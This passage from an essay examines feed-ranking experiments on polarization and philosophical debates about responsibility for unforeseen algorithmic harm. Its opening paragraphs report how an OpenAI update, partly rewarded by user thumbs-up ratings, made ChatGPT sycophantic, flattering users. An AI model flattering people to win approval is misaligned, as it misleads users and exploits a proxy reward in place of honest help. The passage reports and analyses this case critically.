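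The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thought each change looked helpful by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. No engineer wrote an instruction to flatter people, but user ratings can reward flattery.

OpenAI's staff had more warning than Facebook's. They had already discussed the risk of this kind of flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, and the company had published guidelines instructing its models not to flatter users. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic, a rival company, had reported that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. Before release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and a small number of users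 liked the new version in an A/B test. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results and later said that this had been the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak check for flattery because it measured whether people liked the model, and flattery could make them like it more. The testers who felt uneasy had noticed something that the ratings could not show, but they had no figures to weigh against the favourable results.

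OpenAI could therefore have foreseen this specific kind of harm, since it knew the type of fault and could have built a test for it. It seems not to have foreseen how strongly this combination of changes would produce the fault. The case fits the argument from unforeseen consequences less well than it may appear to, because the people who made the decision had been told that something was wrong.

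OpenAI acted within days, while Facebook took well over a year to make even a partial change. Part of the reason is probably that OpenAI's fault was easier to see. Anyone could ask ChatGPT about a terrible business plan, read the praise and post it online. No single user could see that Facebook's ranking was making a Polish party's posts more negative, because that required comparing many posts over many months, and the company held most of the data. OpenAI could also restore an earlier version of its model. Facebook could have restored its old weights, but by then publishers and parties had learned new habits that its engineers could not undo by changing the code.

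## What experiments on feeds show

Political parties in Poland and Spain told Facebook that its 2018 ranking change had made their posts more negative, but politics in both countries might have grown nastier anyway. A randomised experiment can settle this kind of doubt. As in an A/B test, chance decides which users get which ranking, so the groups start out alike on average. If they later differ by more than chance would explain, we can't attribute the difference to users alone, though the neutral-tool view tends to do so.

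An experiment can show that a feed's design makes a difference without showing that the difference is harmful or that the design is to blame for it. A trial might find that a new road layout adds four minutes to journeys. The layout clearly makes a difference, but it may also prevent accidents, and the planners may have had no better option.

Most of the studies below report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another. A rise of 0.1 SD would move someone from the middle of a group to above about 54% of its members. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes zero, researchers call the result "not significant", which means they could not distinguish the effect from chance, though there may still be a small effect. Several studies measure affective polarization, which is hostility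 towards people who support the opposing party.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months, while others kept the usual algorithm (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more untrustworthy ones, but on Facebook they saw less abusive language and more posts from moderate friends. The ranking had a large effect on what people saw, but the researchers found no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or the other main attitudes they measured.

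*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a companion experiment that tested whether feeds divide people by showing them only their own side. It covered 23,377 American Facebook users over the same three months. For some users, the researchers lowered the ranking of everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics, which cut its share of the feed from 53.7% to 36.2%. These users saw less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of their attitudes changed detectably. The sample was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction.

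That is good evidence that like-minded feeds were not quickly making Americans much more hostile. However, politics made up only about 7% of what a typical user saw, so much of what the researchers moved down was probably non-political posts such as holiday pictures. People who saw fewer posts from their own side also responded to a larger share of the ones they did see.

Two of the project's leaders, Stroud and Tucker, did not conclude that algorithms have no effect on attitudes. In a statement published by UT Austin (2023), they said that the trial might have been too short, that the platforms had already been around for a long time, and that people also get information elsewhere.

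#### The emergency changes

Meta changed its feed algorithm while Guess and colleagues were using it for comparison in their experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election to limit false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy material than the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

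The size of this effect can be roughly estimated. If 10% of the chronological feed was untrustworthy, the algorithmic feed, with 41% less, had 5.9%. If the emergency changes had lowered the algorithmic feed's share by 24%, it would have been about 7.8% without them, which is still 22% less than in the chronological feed. The true correction could be larger or smaller, because the two teams defined untrustworthy material differently and the dates do not match exactly.

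The null result on attitudes is also harder to interpret, because for part of the trial the algorithm that people lost was an unusually cautious version. Losing the ordinary version might have affected them differently. According to Courthouse News, Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been forthcoming about the changes. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

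### What engagement ranking promotes

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied the posts that Twitter's ranking selected. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The person then rated all the tweets in random order. Because each person rated both sets, differences between people cannot explain the results, even though the study did not assign people to different feeds.

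The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility between political sides (0.24 SD). They also made readers angrier (0.27 SD) and left them with a worse opinion of the other side (0.17 SD). If the two sets of tweets had been alike, each of these differences would have arisen by chance less than once in a thousand times. Readers also felt slightly happier (0.12 SD), so the ranking seems to favour more than one kind of strong feeling.

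Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones they had rated, which bears on the defence that the ranking shows people angry posts because they want them. Overall, people slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets to the chronological ones (0.06 SD), but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones (0.18 SD). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with engagement ranking, so for political posts, time spent was a poor proxy for what people said they wanted.

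The researchers also re-sorted each person's tweets by what the person had asked for. This reduced anger and hostility, but mainly by removing posts from the other side and insults aimed at the reader's own side, while insults aimed at the other side stayed about as common as before. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this problem. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person, and a platform with millions might do better. Still, letting users choose does not make a ranking neutral, since people may ask for a feed that is unfair to their opponents.

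### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of the effects of hostile posts. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they loaded. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and the researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts down for some people and inserted extra ones at random points in the feed for others, for a week. Each group had its own comparison group, whose feeds stayed the same.

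People rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group, with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be tiny, though it is reassuring that they went in opposite directions, as expected. In surveys inside the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 among people who saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 among those who saw more. These emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey.

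Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of the changes in warmth to about three years of change in American polarization. This doesn't mean that a week of less hostile feeds reverses that change. Nobody measured whether the effect lasted beyond the day after the trial.

The researchers found no significant change in how often people visited, how long they stayed or how much they liked and shared. A company might therefore be able to demote hostile posts without losing much business. However, most of the estimates pointed towards less engagement when people saw fewer hostile posts, and a bigger trial might detect a loss. Hostile political posts did not get more engagement than moderate political ones, although political posts got more than other posts. Ranking by engagement may therefore promote hostility partly because it promotes political posts.

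### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the 2020 trial, Guess and colleagues switched algorithms off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues studied the effects of switching one on as well as off in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could look separately at people who gained the algorithm and people who lost it.

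| Outcome | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 SD (not significant) | 0.00 SD (not significant) |

The confidence interval for the shift in political views ran from 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations. People whose algorithm was switched on became more likely, for example, to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. Switching the algorithm off had no such effect, and a lack of data doesn't explain the difference, because 3,759 people took part in that arm of the study and 1,206 in the other.

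Gauthier and colleagues suggest a reason for the asymmetry. The algorithm showed people more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many by news organisations. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then filled their chronological feeds too. Someone who later turns the algorithm off still follows the accounts it introduced. If this is right, the algorithms could have influenced people years before the 2020 trial without the trial finding any effect on attitudes.

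This explanation is plausible but not proven. People were randomly assigned a feed for the trial, but they had chosen their earlier feeds themselves. Those who had picked the chronological feed were somewhat older and better educated. The researchers adjusted for such differences and got similar results, but could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a liking for control.

### Half an hour of slanted videos

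For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people in all. Viewers watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four suggestions. Some viewers got three suggestions that took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got an even split. Another experiment compared videos that grew steadily more extreme with videos that did not.

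The slanted suggestions changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but the researchers detected no polarizing effect on their attitudes. This counts against the popular story that a few videos turn an ordinary viewer into an extremist. It is much weaker evidence about years of viewing, since each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes. The researchers also say they cannot rule out effects on a small number of vulnerable people.

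### Why one trial found a change in hostility

| Study | What the researchers changed | How long | Effect on hostility to the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed in place of the algorithm | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less from like-minded sources | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on or off | 7 weeks | None detected |
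| Liu and colleagues | More one-sided video suggestions | Up to 30 minutes | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts moved down or up | 7 days | About 2 degrees less or 2.5 degrees more |

Piccardi and colleagues found a change in a trial that lasted only a week, so length cannot fully explain why the other trials found none. Their trial changed how many hostile posts people saw, while the others changed the feed in broader ways that could have opposing effects. In 2020, for instance, the chronological feed showed people more political content but less abuse.

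The results may also conflict less than they seem. If people's ratings on the 100-degree scale have a standard deviation of about 20 degrees, a change of 2 degrees is 0.1 SD. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects of 0.12 SD or more, so they could have missed an effect of 0.1 SD.

### Polarised networks among simulated users

A defender of the neutral-tool view can argue that people would sort themselves into hostile camps on any platform. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) offer some support for this in *Can We Fix Social Media?*. They simulated a social network with 500 users, each played by a language model with a character based on a real American's answers to an election survey. The simulated users could post, repost and follow one another.

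The users soon divided along party lines. About 92% of the links between users who both had a party were between members of the same party. A tenth of the users had at least three-quarters of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more influence (a correlation of about 0.1).

Larooij and Törnberg's basic model filled half of each user's feed with widely reposted posts from strangers, so it isn't quite true that these patterns arose without recommendation algorithms, as they say. A better test is the version that replaced those posts with recent ones in chronological order. Attention became much more equal, and the most-followed user had 56 followers on average instead of 203. But the division between parties remained, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger.

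They also tried five other changes. The most successful change favoured posts that showed empathy and reasoning. It weakened the connection between partisanship and influence, but the share of links within parties fell only to about 87%, and attention became slightly more concentrated.

The simulation shows that networks can divide without ranking by popularity if users behave as the simulated ones did, but real people may behave differently. A language model told to play a Republican may follow other Republicans more consistently than a real Republican would, because it has little other information about the person it is playing. Even if real networks would divide without ranking, ranking could still make the division worse, just as smoking causes lung cancer although some people who never smoked get it.

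The result doesn't make the platform neutral either, because somebody designed the repost button and the rule that reposts introduce people to new accounts. Larooij and Törnberg blame this basic structure. If they are right, critics who look only at the ranking are examining too little of the design.

Simulations can also help engineers decide which changes to try on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) reports a test with 13,835 simulated users who saw real posts from X. Moving verified news to prominent positions increased engagement with it more than adding extra news or attaching a celebrity's name did. The effect of adding extra news went in the same direction as in a similar study of people. But the test measured engagement with news, which is again a proxy, since people can click on a good article and learn nothing from it.

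### Whether the difference is harmful and the design to blame

These studies leave little doubt that ranking affects what people see and how long they stay. There is also reasonable evidence that it can change some opinions and feelings. The claim that users alone determine a feed's effects is therefore false, although the effects still depend partly on the user. The political shift that Gauthier and colleagues found, for instance, seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

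Harm is harder to establish because it depends on what is good for people. Even if they accept all the study's results, a conservative may think that X's algorithm corrected some users' mistakes about Ukraine, while a liberal may think that it misled them. They might both agree that a company should not shift people's politics in either direction without telling them, but that is a moral claim, and no experiment tested it. The case for harm is stronger in Piccardi and colleagues' trial, since few people want to be angrier. But some anger is justified, and a citizen may need to know that a politician's supporters are calling for violence.

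Anyone who blames a feed's design has to compare it with another design, and the chronological feed is not a neutral standard. In 2020 the chronological feed showed people more untrustworthy posts and less abuse than the algorithmic feed did, so which was better depends on how much each of these matters.

A trial also can't divide the blame between a ranking and the people who write the posts. Piccardi and colleagues kept the posts much the same and varied their order, so the order caused the difference they found. If they had kept the order the same and replaced the hostile posts with friendly ones, they would probably have found a difference too. A grass fire needs both a spark and dry grass, and an experiment could show that either one makes a difference.

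The case against a design is strongest when engineers could use a better one with few drawbacks. Demoting hostile posts looks like a promising alternative, though somebody would have to decide which posts count as hostile, and a company could abuse that power.

### What short trials on individuals miss

The most obvious gap in these experiments is slow effects. A habit of distrust might take years to form, and a seven-week study would miss it. In a summary published by the University of St.Gallen, Gauthier and colleagues say that deep political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions about current issues. But effects can also weaken over time, as people get used to a feed or lose interest in it.

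Trials on individuals also miss most of what happens when creators adapt. As in the example of the two publishers, a ranking can change what creators have reason to write, and their posts reach everyone, including the comparison group. Suppose 10% of posts in a chronological feed are hostile, and a new ranking raises this to 15% for its users. Over several years creators learn to write twice as many hostile posts, so the figures become 20% and 30%. A trial then would find a difference of 10 percentage points. But without the ranking the figure would still be 10%, so the real effect on its users is 20 points, and people with chronological feeds also see twice as many hostile posts because of it.

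An average effect can be small even when a few people are seriously affected. If one person in a hundred became 40 degrees colder towards the other party and nobody else changed, the average would fall by 0.4 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues could not have detected a change that small, since their confidence intervals extend about 2 degrees on each side of the estimate.

Results also go out of date. X has since rebuilt its ranking around a model adapted from Grok-1, so the trials of 2023 and 2024 tested earlier versions. Bagchi and colleagues add that researchers register their plans in advance but platforms do not register changes to their algorithms, so a company that knew about a study could improve its feed while the study was running. Gauthier and colleagues did not need X's cooperation, but they mostly relied on participants to report whether they had kept to their assigned feed.

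A company could measure more of these effects by changing the ranking for whole countries at a time, in random order. Newspapers and parties that write mainly for one country would then have a reason to adapt while the trial was running. In 2020, Facebook reduced its boost for widely reshared posts in only a few countries. If it had chosen those countries at random from a longer list and let outsiders compare the results, we might know much more about how ranking affects what people write.

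## Responsibility for harm that nobody foresaw

A trial in randomly chosen countries could show that a ranking rule had made public debate nastier, but whether the engineers who wrote the rule deserved blame would depend on what they knew, what they should have known and what they could have done instead.

### Value, cause and blame

Whether a system is value-laden, whether it caused harm and who is to blame are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others. A voting machine designed to lose one party's votes is value-laden if any artefact is, but it harms nobody before it is used. A kitchen knife may be neutral, yet a shopkeeper who knowingly sells it to a customer planning a stabbing is partly to blame. A well-built bridge can crush people in an earthquake stronger than any on record, even though nobody did anything wrong.

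Whether designers intended a harm and whether they are to blame for it are separate questions, but the answer to the first can be evidence about the second. If designers intended a harm and it happened, they are very probably to blame for it. Nobody intends a harm that nobody foresaw, so blame for unforeseen harm can't be inferred in this way.

### Pitt's worry and Speer's excuse

Pitt has a moral reason for insisting that technology is neutral. He worries that people who attribute values to a machine will use those values to excuse their own choices. "You can't blame the machine," he writes in a passage that Miller quotes.

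Miller replies that technology does make people do things. Neighbours have to walk round a wall built around a luxury housing complex, and employees return to their desks sooner if the toilet seats at work are uncomfortable. These examples show that objects influence people, but that influence is little excuse for what people do, since no feed forces anyone to insult a stranger.

Miller's better reply is that makers and sellers can also use neutrality as an excuse. Weapons companies, for example, say they merely provide neutral tools. Miller also discusses Eric Katz's example of Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and later his armaments minister. At the Nuremberg trials, Speer presented himself as a man who dealt with the technical side of buildings and was not concerned with politics. He later wrote that he had exploited "the technician's often blind devotion to his task", and that technology's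 apparent neutrality had left technicians without scruples.

Speer's account is good evidence that belief in neutrality can be dangerous, but it does not show that the belief is false. The excuse fails even if technology is neutral. The judges at Nuremberg convicted him over his use of forced labour without needing to decide whether an armaments factory embodies a value. Pitt's worry has the same weakness, because a gunman who says that his rifle corrupted him may be right about the rifle and still be guilty of murder.

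### Matthias's responsibility gap

Speer knew about the forced labour. It is harder to say who is responsible when a machine's makers did not know what it would do. A responsibility gap is a situation in which a machine causes harm and no person meets the conditions for being held responsible. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that learning machines create such situations:

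1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The makers of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it will do after it has learned from its surroundings.
3. The people who operate it cannot do so either.
4. So when the machine causes harm, there may be nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible.

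Matthias says that an ordinary machine's manual describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator enough control to take responsibility for using it. Candles need no manual because everyone knows how they work. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

A machine that learns does not keep behaving as its manual describes. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. In another example, a robot dog learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a small child, although nobody wrote the rule that led to the accident. Engineers cannot remove all such errors in advance, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.

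Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give up these machines. That may be true of lifts in a ninety-floor tower, but it is less convincing for feeds. A company can show posts in chronological order, so using a learning system to rank them is a decision that somebody can be asked to defend.

#### Foresight

Matthias says that people must know "the particular facts" surrounding their actions. Taken strictly, this requires far too much. The pool manager in the earlier example does not know who will slip, but we would blame him for ignoring slippery tiles, because this kind of harm is foreseeable.

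Matthias considers a reply of this sort in a footnote. Manufacturers might know, for example, that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance. He answers that this guarantees nothing about any particular lift, so it doesn't help decide who is responsible. But a firm with 1,000 such lifts should expect about 30 to do worse, and it could give all of them a rule that nobody waits longer than five minutes. In another footnote, he concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate point, but people who have been harmed often want to know whether someone should have acted differently before the accident.

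Some kinds of harm are easier to foresee when a feed has many users, even if nobody can predict which users will be harmed. Suppose a new ranking rule gives each user a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm, such as a relapse into an eating disorder. Among 50 million users, the expected number of victims is 500, and there will almost certainly be at least one.

Designers also now know more about proxies. Since the problems with Facebook's 2018 formula and OpenAI's flattering chatbot became public, anyone who trains a system to maximise replies or approval has had reason to expect some of the harmful ways it might get them. Engineers can do more with a specific warning, such as that rewarding replies may reward insults, than with the general warning that optimising a proxy at scale tends to cause harm.

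Some kinds of effect are hard to foresee at all. Few engineers would have thought to check whether ranking had changed the meaning of friendship, as the Facebook employee thought it had. If an effect like that turned out to be harmful, they would have a reasonable excuse under Matthias's first premise.

#### Control

Matthias is right that no engineer picks the individual posts. But a company can still reduce the risk of harm, because it chooses its feed's ranking objective, when to launch it, what to measure afterwards and whether to reverse the change. The feed also runs on the company's own servers, which record every user response, so the company can detect and correct problems much more easily than the operators of a Mars vehicle, another of Matthias's examples, who wait 20 minutes for signals to arrive.

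Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is fair to blame a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. They think it is more controversial to blame the developers, who have less power over the decision.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes dividing the concept of a responsibility gap into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Treating knowledge and control separately makes sense for feeds because engineers can often change a ranking rule within hours but do not know that they should, and it is partly up to them to find out.

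#### Carelessness, luck and answerability

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) imagines an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle and sends it out without trying to anticipate the risks. It injures bystanders. She could not have predicted its behaviour precisely, but she is to blame because she did not try. Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only if nobody was careless or malicious. He then challenges those who believe in such gaps to describe conduct that we would blame if it led an ordinary machine to cause damage, but that is excusable if the machine is autonomous, and it is hard to think of an example.

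He also argues that any remaining gaps would do little damage, because people would still be blamed for carelessness and so have a reason to take care. That is too optimistic about feeds, since the threat of blame works only if outsiders can find out who was careless, and most of the evidence is in companies' private records. A manager who deserves blame may therefore be fairly sure of escaping it.

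Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This dispute is mostly about the word "gap". If it means that responsibility is missing where it ought to exist, a gap is a problem by definition. Königs uses the word more broadly, for any case in which a machine's autonomy leaves nobody responsible, and some of those cases may just be bad luck.

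Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller similarly note that bridges sometimes collapse through bad luck, with nobody at fault. They think we can accept the same of AI if its makers keep the risk as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that people still disagree about what counts as reasonable care for AI, and that engineers should not decide this alone. They note that courts have become less willing to rely only on doctors' opinions about what counts as medical negligence.

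They also point out that responsibility can be lacking in ways other than blame. People may be unable to explain their decisions to one another, public officials may be unable to explain theirs to citizens, and the people who build a system may not see preventing harm as their job. They describe a manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that their effects on wellbeing are not her responsibility. Identifying who was to blame for an accident will not necessarily change her mind before the next launch.

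Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI leaves us with too many responsible people, not too few. He discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Blaming the driver would be wrong, but it would be appalling for him to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener says the driver has to answer to the parents, by explaining what happened and assuring them that he took care, because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. By the same test, engineers, testers, managers and users may all have to answer for one accident involving AI.

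Kiener admits that this is awkward, since it is impractical to question everyone and unfair to pick out a few. A company could largely avoid the problem by naming, before launch, the person who will answer for a ranking rule. Matthias could say that his gap remains, because the person who answers for a harm is not necessarily to blame for it. But if everyone took proper care, it is not clear that anyone should be blamed.

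Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* argues more generally that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technology. Our practices do adapt, and people may come to expect tests that nobody thinks of today. Still, it would be unfair to blame an engineer for failing to meet a standard that people agreed on only later.

### Whether a computer can be accountable

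If no person is responsible for a harm, perhaps the machine can be accountable. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that an artificial agent can be a source of good or evil, and accountable for it, even if it has no mind and so cannot be responsible as a person can. Such an agent must respond to its surroundings, change its state without outside prompting, and adapt the rules by which it changes. A feed that learns arguably meets all three conditions. Their suggested sanctions were modifying, disconnecting and deleting the agent.

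These measures are sensible responses to a harmful feed, but they don't hold the feed accountable, just as a council doesn't hold a rotten tree accountable by felling it. Retraining a feed does not compensate anybody or explain why nobody checked it sooner. Pitt's worry is serious here, because a company would be glad if the public were satisfied with punishing an algorithm.

Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. Unlike a rock, a system has its designers' intentions built into it, and what it does can matter morally. But it has no intentions of its own, and we cannot judge its behaviour separately from that of the people who design and use it. Her account fits an ordinary feed better, because people choose the feed's objective. It does not fill Matthias's responsibility gap, because we still have to work out whether any of the designers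 or users did wrong.

### Negligence and recklessness

The philosopher Heather Douglas distinguishes recklessness from negligence, and Stinson applies this distinction to algorithms. People are reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they are unaware of a risk they should have known about.

It can be hard to say what people should have known. Stinson thinks Toronto's alphabetical classes may be a borderline case. A clearer example is a 2016 study by Wu and Zhang, who claimed that software could predict criminality from photographs of faces. According to Stinson, the software mislabelled people without convictions more than half the time. Wu and Zhang apparently expected no harm, but Stinson calls the study negligent because the flaws in similar nineteenth-century attempts are well documented.

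#### One feed at three dates

A company can go from being innocent to being reckless without changing its code. Suppose its feed carries 10 million replies a day, of which 1 million are hostile. In January its engineers give predicted replies more weight. By June there are 11 million replies a day, of which 1.5 million are hostile. Friendly and hostile replies have each increased by half a million a day.

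Before the launch, nobody at the company knows this will happen. If the engineers study what went wrong on other platforms, count hostile replies in a trial, find no increase and plan to keep counting, they have probably done enough and are unlucky, like the lorry driver. If they count only the total number of replies, they are negligent, because by now a careful team would know that insults get replies. The same omission might have been excusable in the early days of social media.

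In June an analyst notices the increase and warns her managers. The ranking may not be the cause, because an election is under way, so it is sensible for the managers to order an experiment. If they ignore the warning, they can no longer say they were unaware of the risk. But they are reckless only if the risk is also unreasonable, and the new rule does have the benefit of bringing people friendly replies.

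So it matters whether the company has a better option. Suppose the engineers estimate that giving the extra weight only to replies between friends would keep 400,000 of the extra friendly replies a day and, if the ranking caused the extra hostile ones, remove 400,000 of those. Even if the managers think there is only a 50% chance that it did, they can expect to prevent 200,000 hostile replies a day while losing 100,000 friendly ones. Leaving the rule alone while they wait is hard to defend unless a friendly reply does more than twice as much good as a hostile one does harm. In 90 days, people would receive 45 million more hostile replies than under the old rule.

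The experiment ends in September. The company has restored the old weight in a randomly chosen half of its countries, and hostile replies have fallen there but not elsewhere. From then on, the managers can foresee the harm. If they keep the rule unchanged, they are knowingly causing the extra hostility, and the fact that a learning system selects the posts does not excuse them.

The September result does not make the January launch reckless, because nobody had it then. The company may still owe something to people harmed in the meantime. Königs distinguishes being to blame for damage from having a duty to pay for it, and he doubts that it is always unjust to make blameless people pay. For example, someone who takes the wrong coat from a restaurant by an honest mistake still has to give it back.

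People at the company also differ in how far they are at fault. The analyst did what she should have done. A manager who buried her warning was at fault, but an engineer who never saw it may have nothing to apologise for after January.

### Testing, monitoring and reversing

If engineers can be negligent before a launch, they have a duty to test for the kinds of harm others have already run into. They also have to monitor the feed after launch, including for harms that nobody has complained about yet. Discovering a harm is of little use if they cannot undo it, so they should plan how to reverse a change before they make it.

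In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma that makes these duties hard to fulfil. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they do know, it has become so much a part of people's lives that changing it is slow and expensive.

The dilemma may still apply to feeds, even though an engineer can restore an old weight in an afternoon. Facebook's 2018 change and the 2023 trial on X suggest that even after a ranking is replaced, creators may keep the habits they formed under it, and users may keep following the accounts they began following under it. A company can reduce the problem by launching a change in a few countries first and waiting long enough for creators there to adapt. This exposes fewer people to a mistake, though those few take the risk for everyone else.

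Long testing can also harm people by delaying changes that would help them. Suppose a different change would remove half a million hostile replies a day. If the company tests it for six months before launching it, people will receive about 90 million hostile replies that the change would have prevented. Requiring long trials of every change in effect protects the current ranking, which may never have passed such a trial.

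Engineers who revise a feed every few weeks cannot test each revision for a year. It seems reasonable to ask for more testing if a change would be hard to reverse or could do serious harm. A new ranking objective for thirteen-year-olds needs a great deal of testing, far more than a new typeface, and people outside the company should help decide how much is enough.

### What remains with users

Kiener, following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, argues that a person's responsibility does not shrink as more people share it. A woman who writes a cruel reply knows what she is doing and could stop. She is no less to blame when engineers have carelessly rewarded cruelty, and they are still responsible for doing so.

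People who only respond to what a feed shows them have a much smaller share of the responsibility. Kiener describes a car owner who fits fuel-efficient tyres with poor grip. The car's software misclassifies a gap in the fog as a clear road and speeds up, and the car skids and crashes. Neither the tyres nor the software would have caused the crash alone, and Kiener says that both the owner and the software's designer have to answer for it. A reader who replies angrily to a provocative post also contributes to what the feed does next, but cannot practically learn what one reply will do, whereas the car owner could have found out how well the tyres grip.

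Users' excuses can also weaken over time. If the company publishes its September findings, people will know that angry replies help spread the posts that annoy them. As with publishers, this knowledge counts more against a commentator with two million followers who keeps provoking strangers than against someone whose restraint would make little difference.
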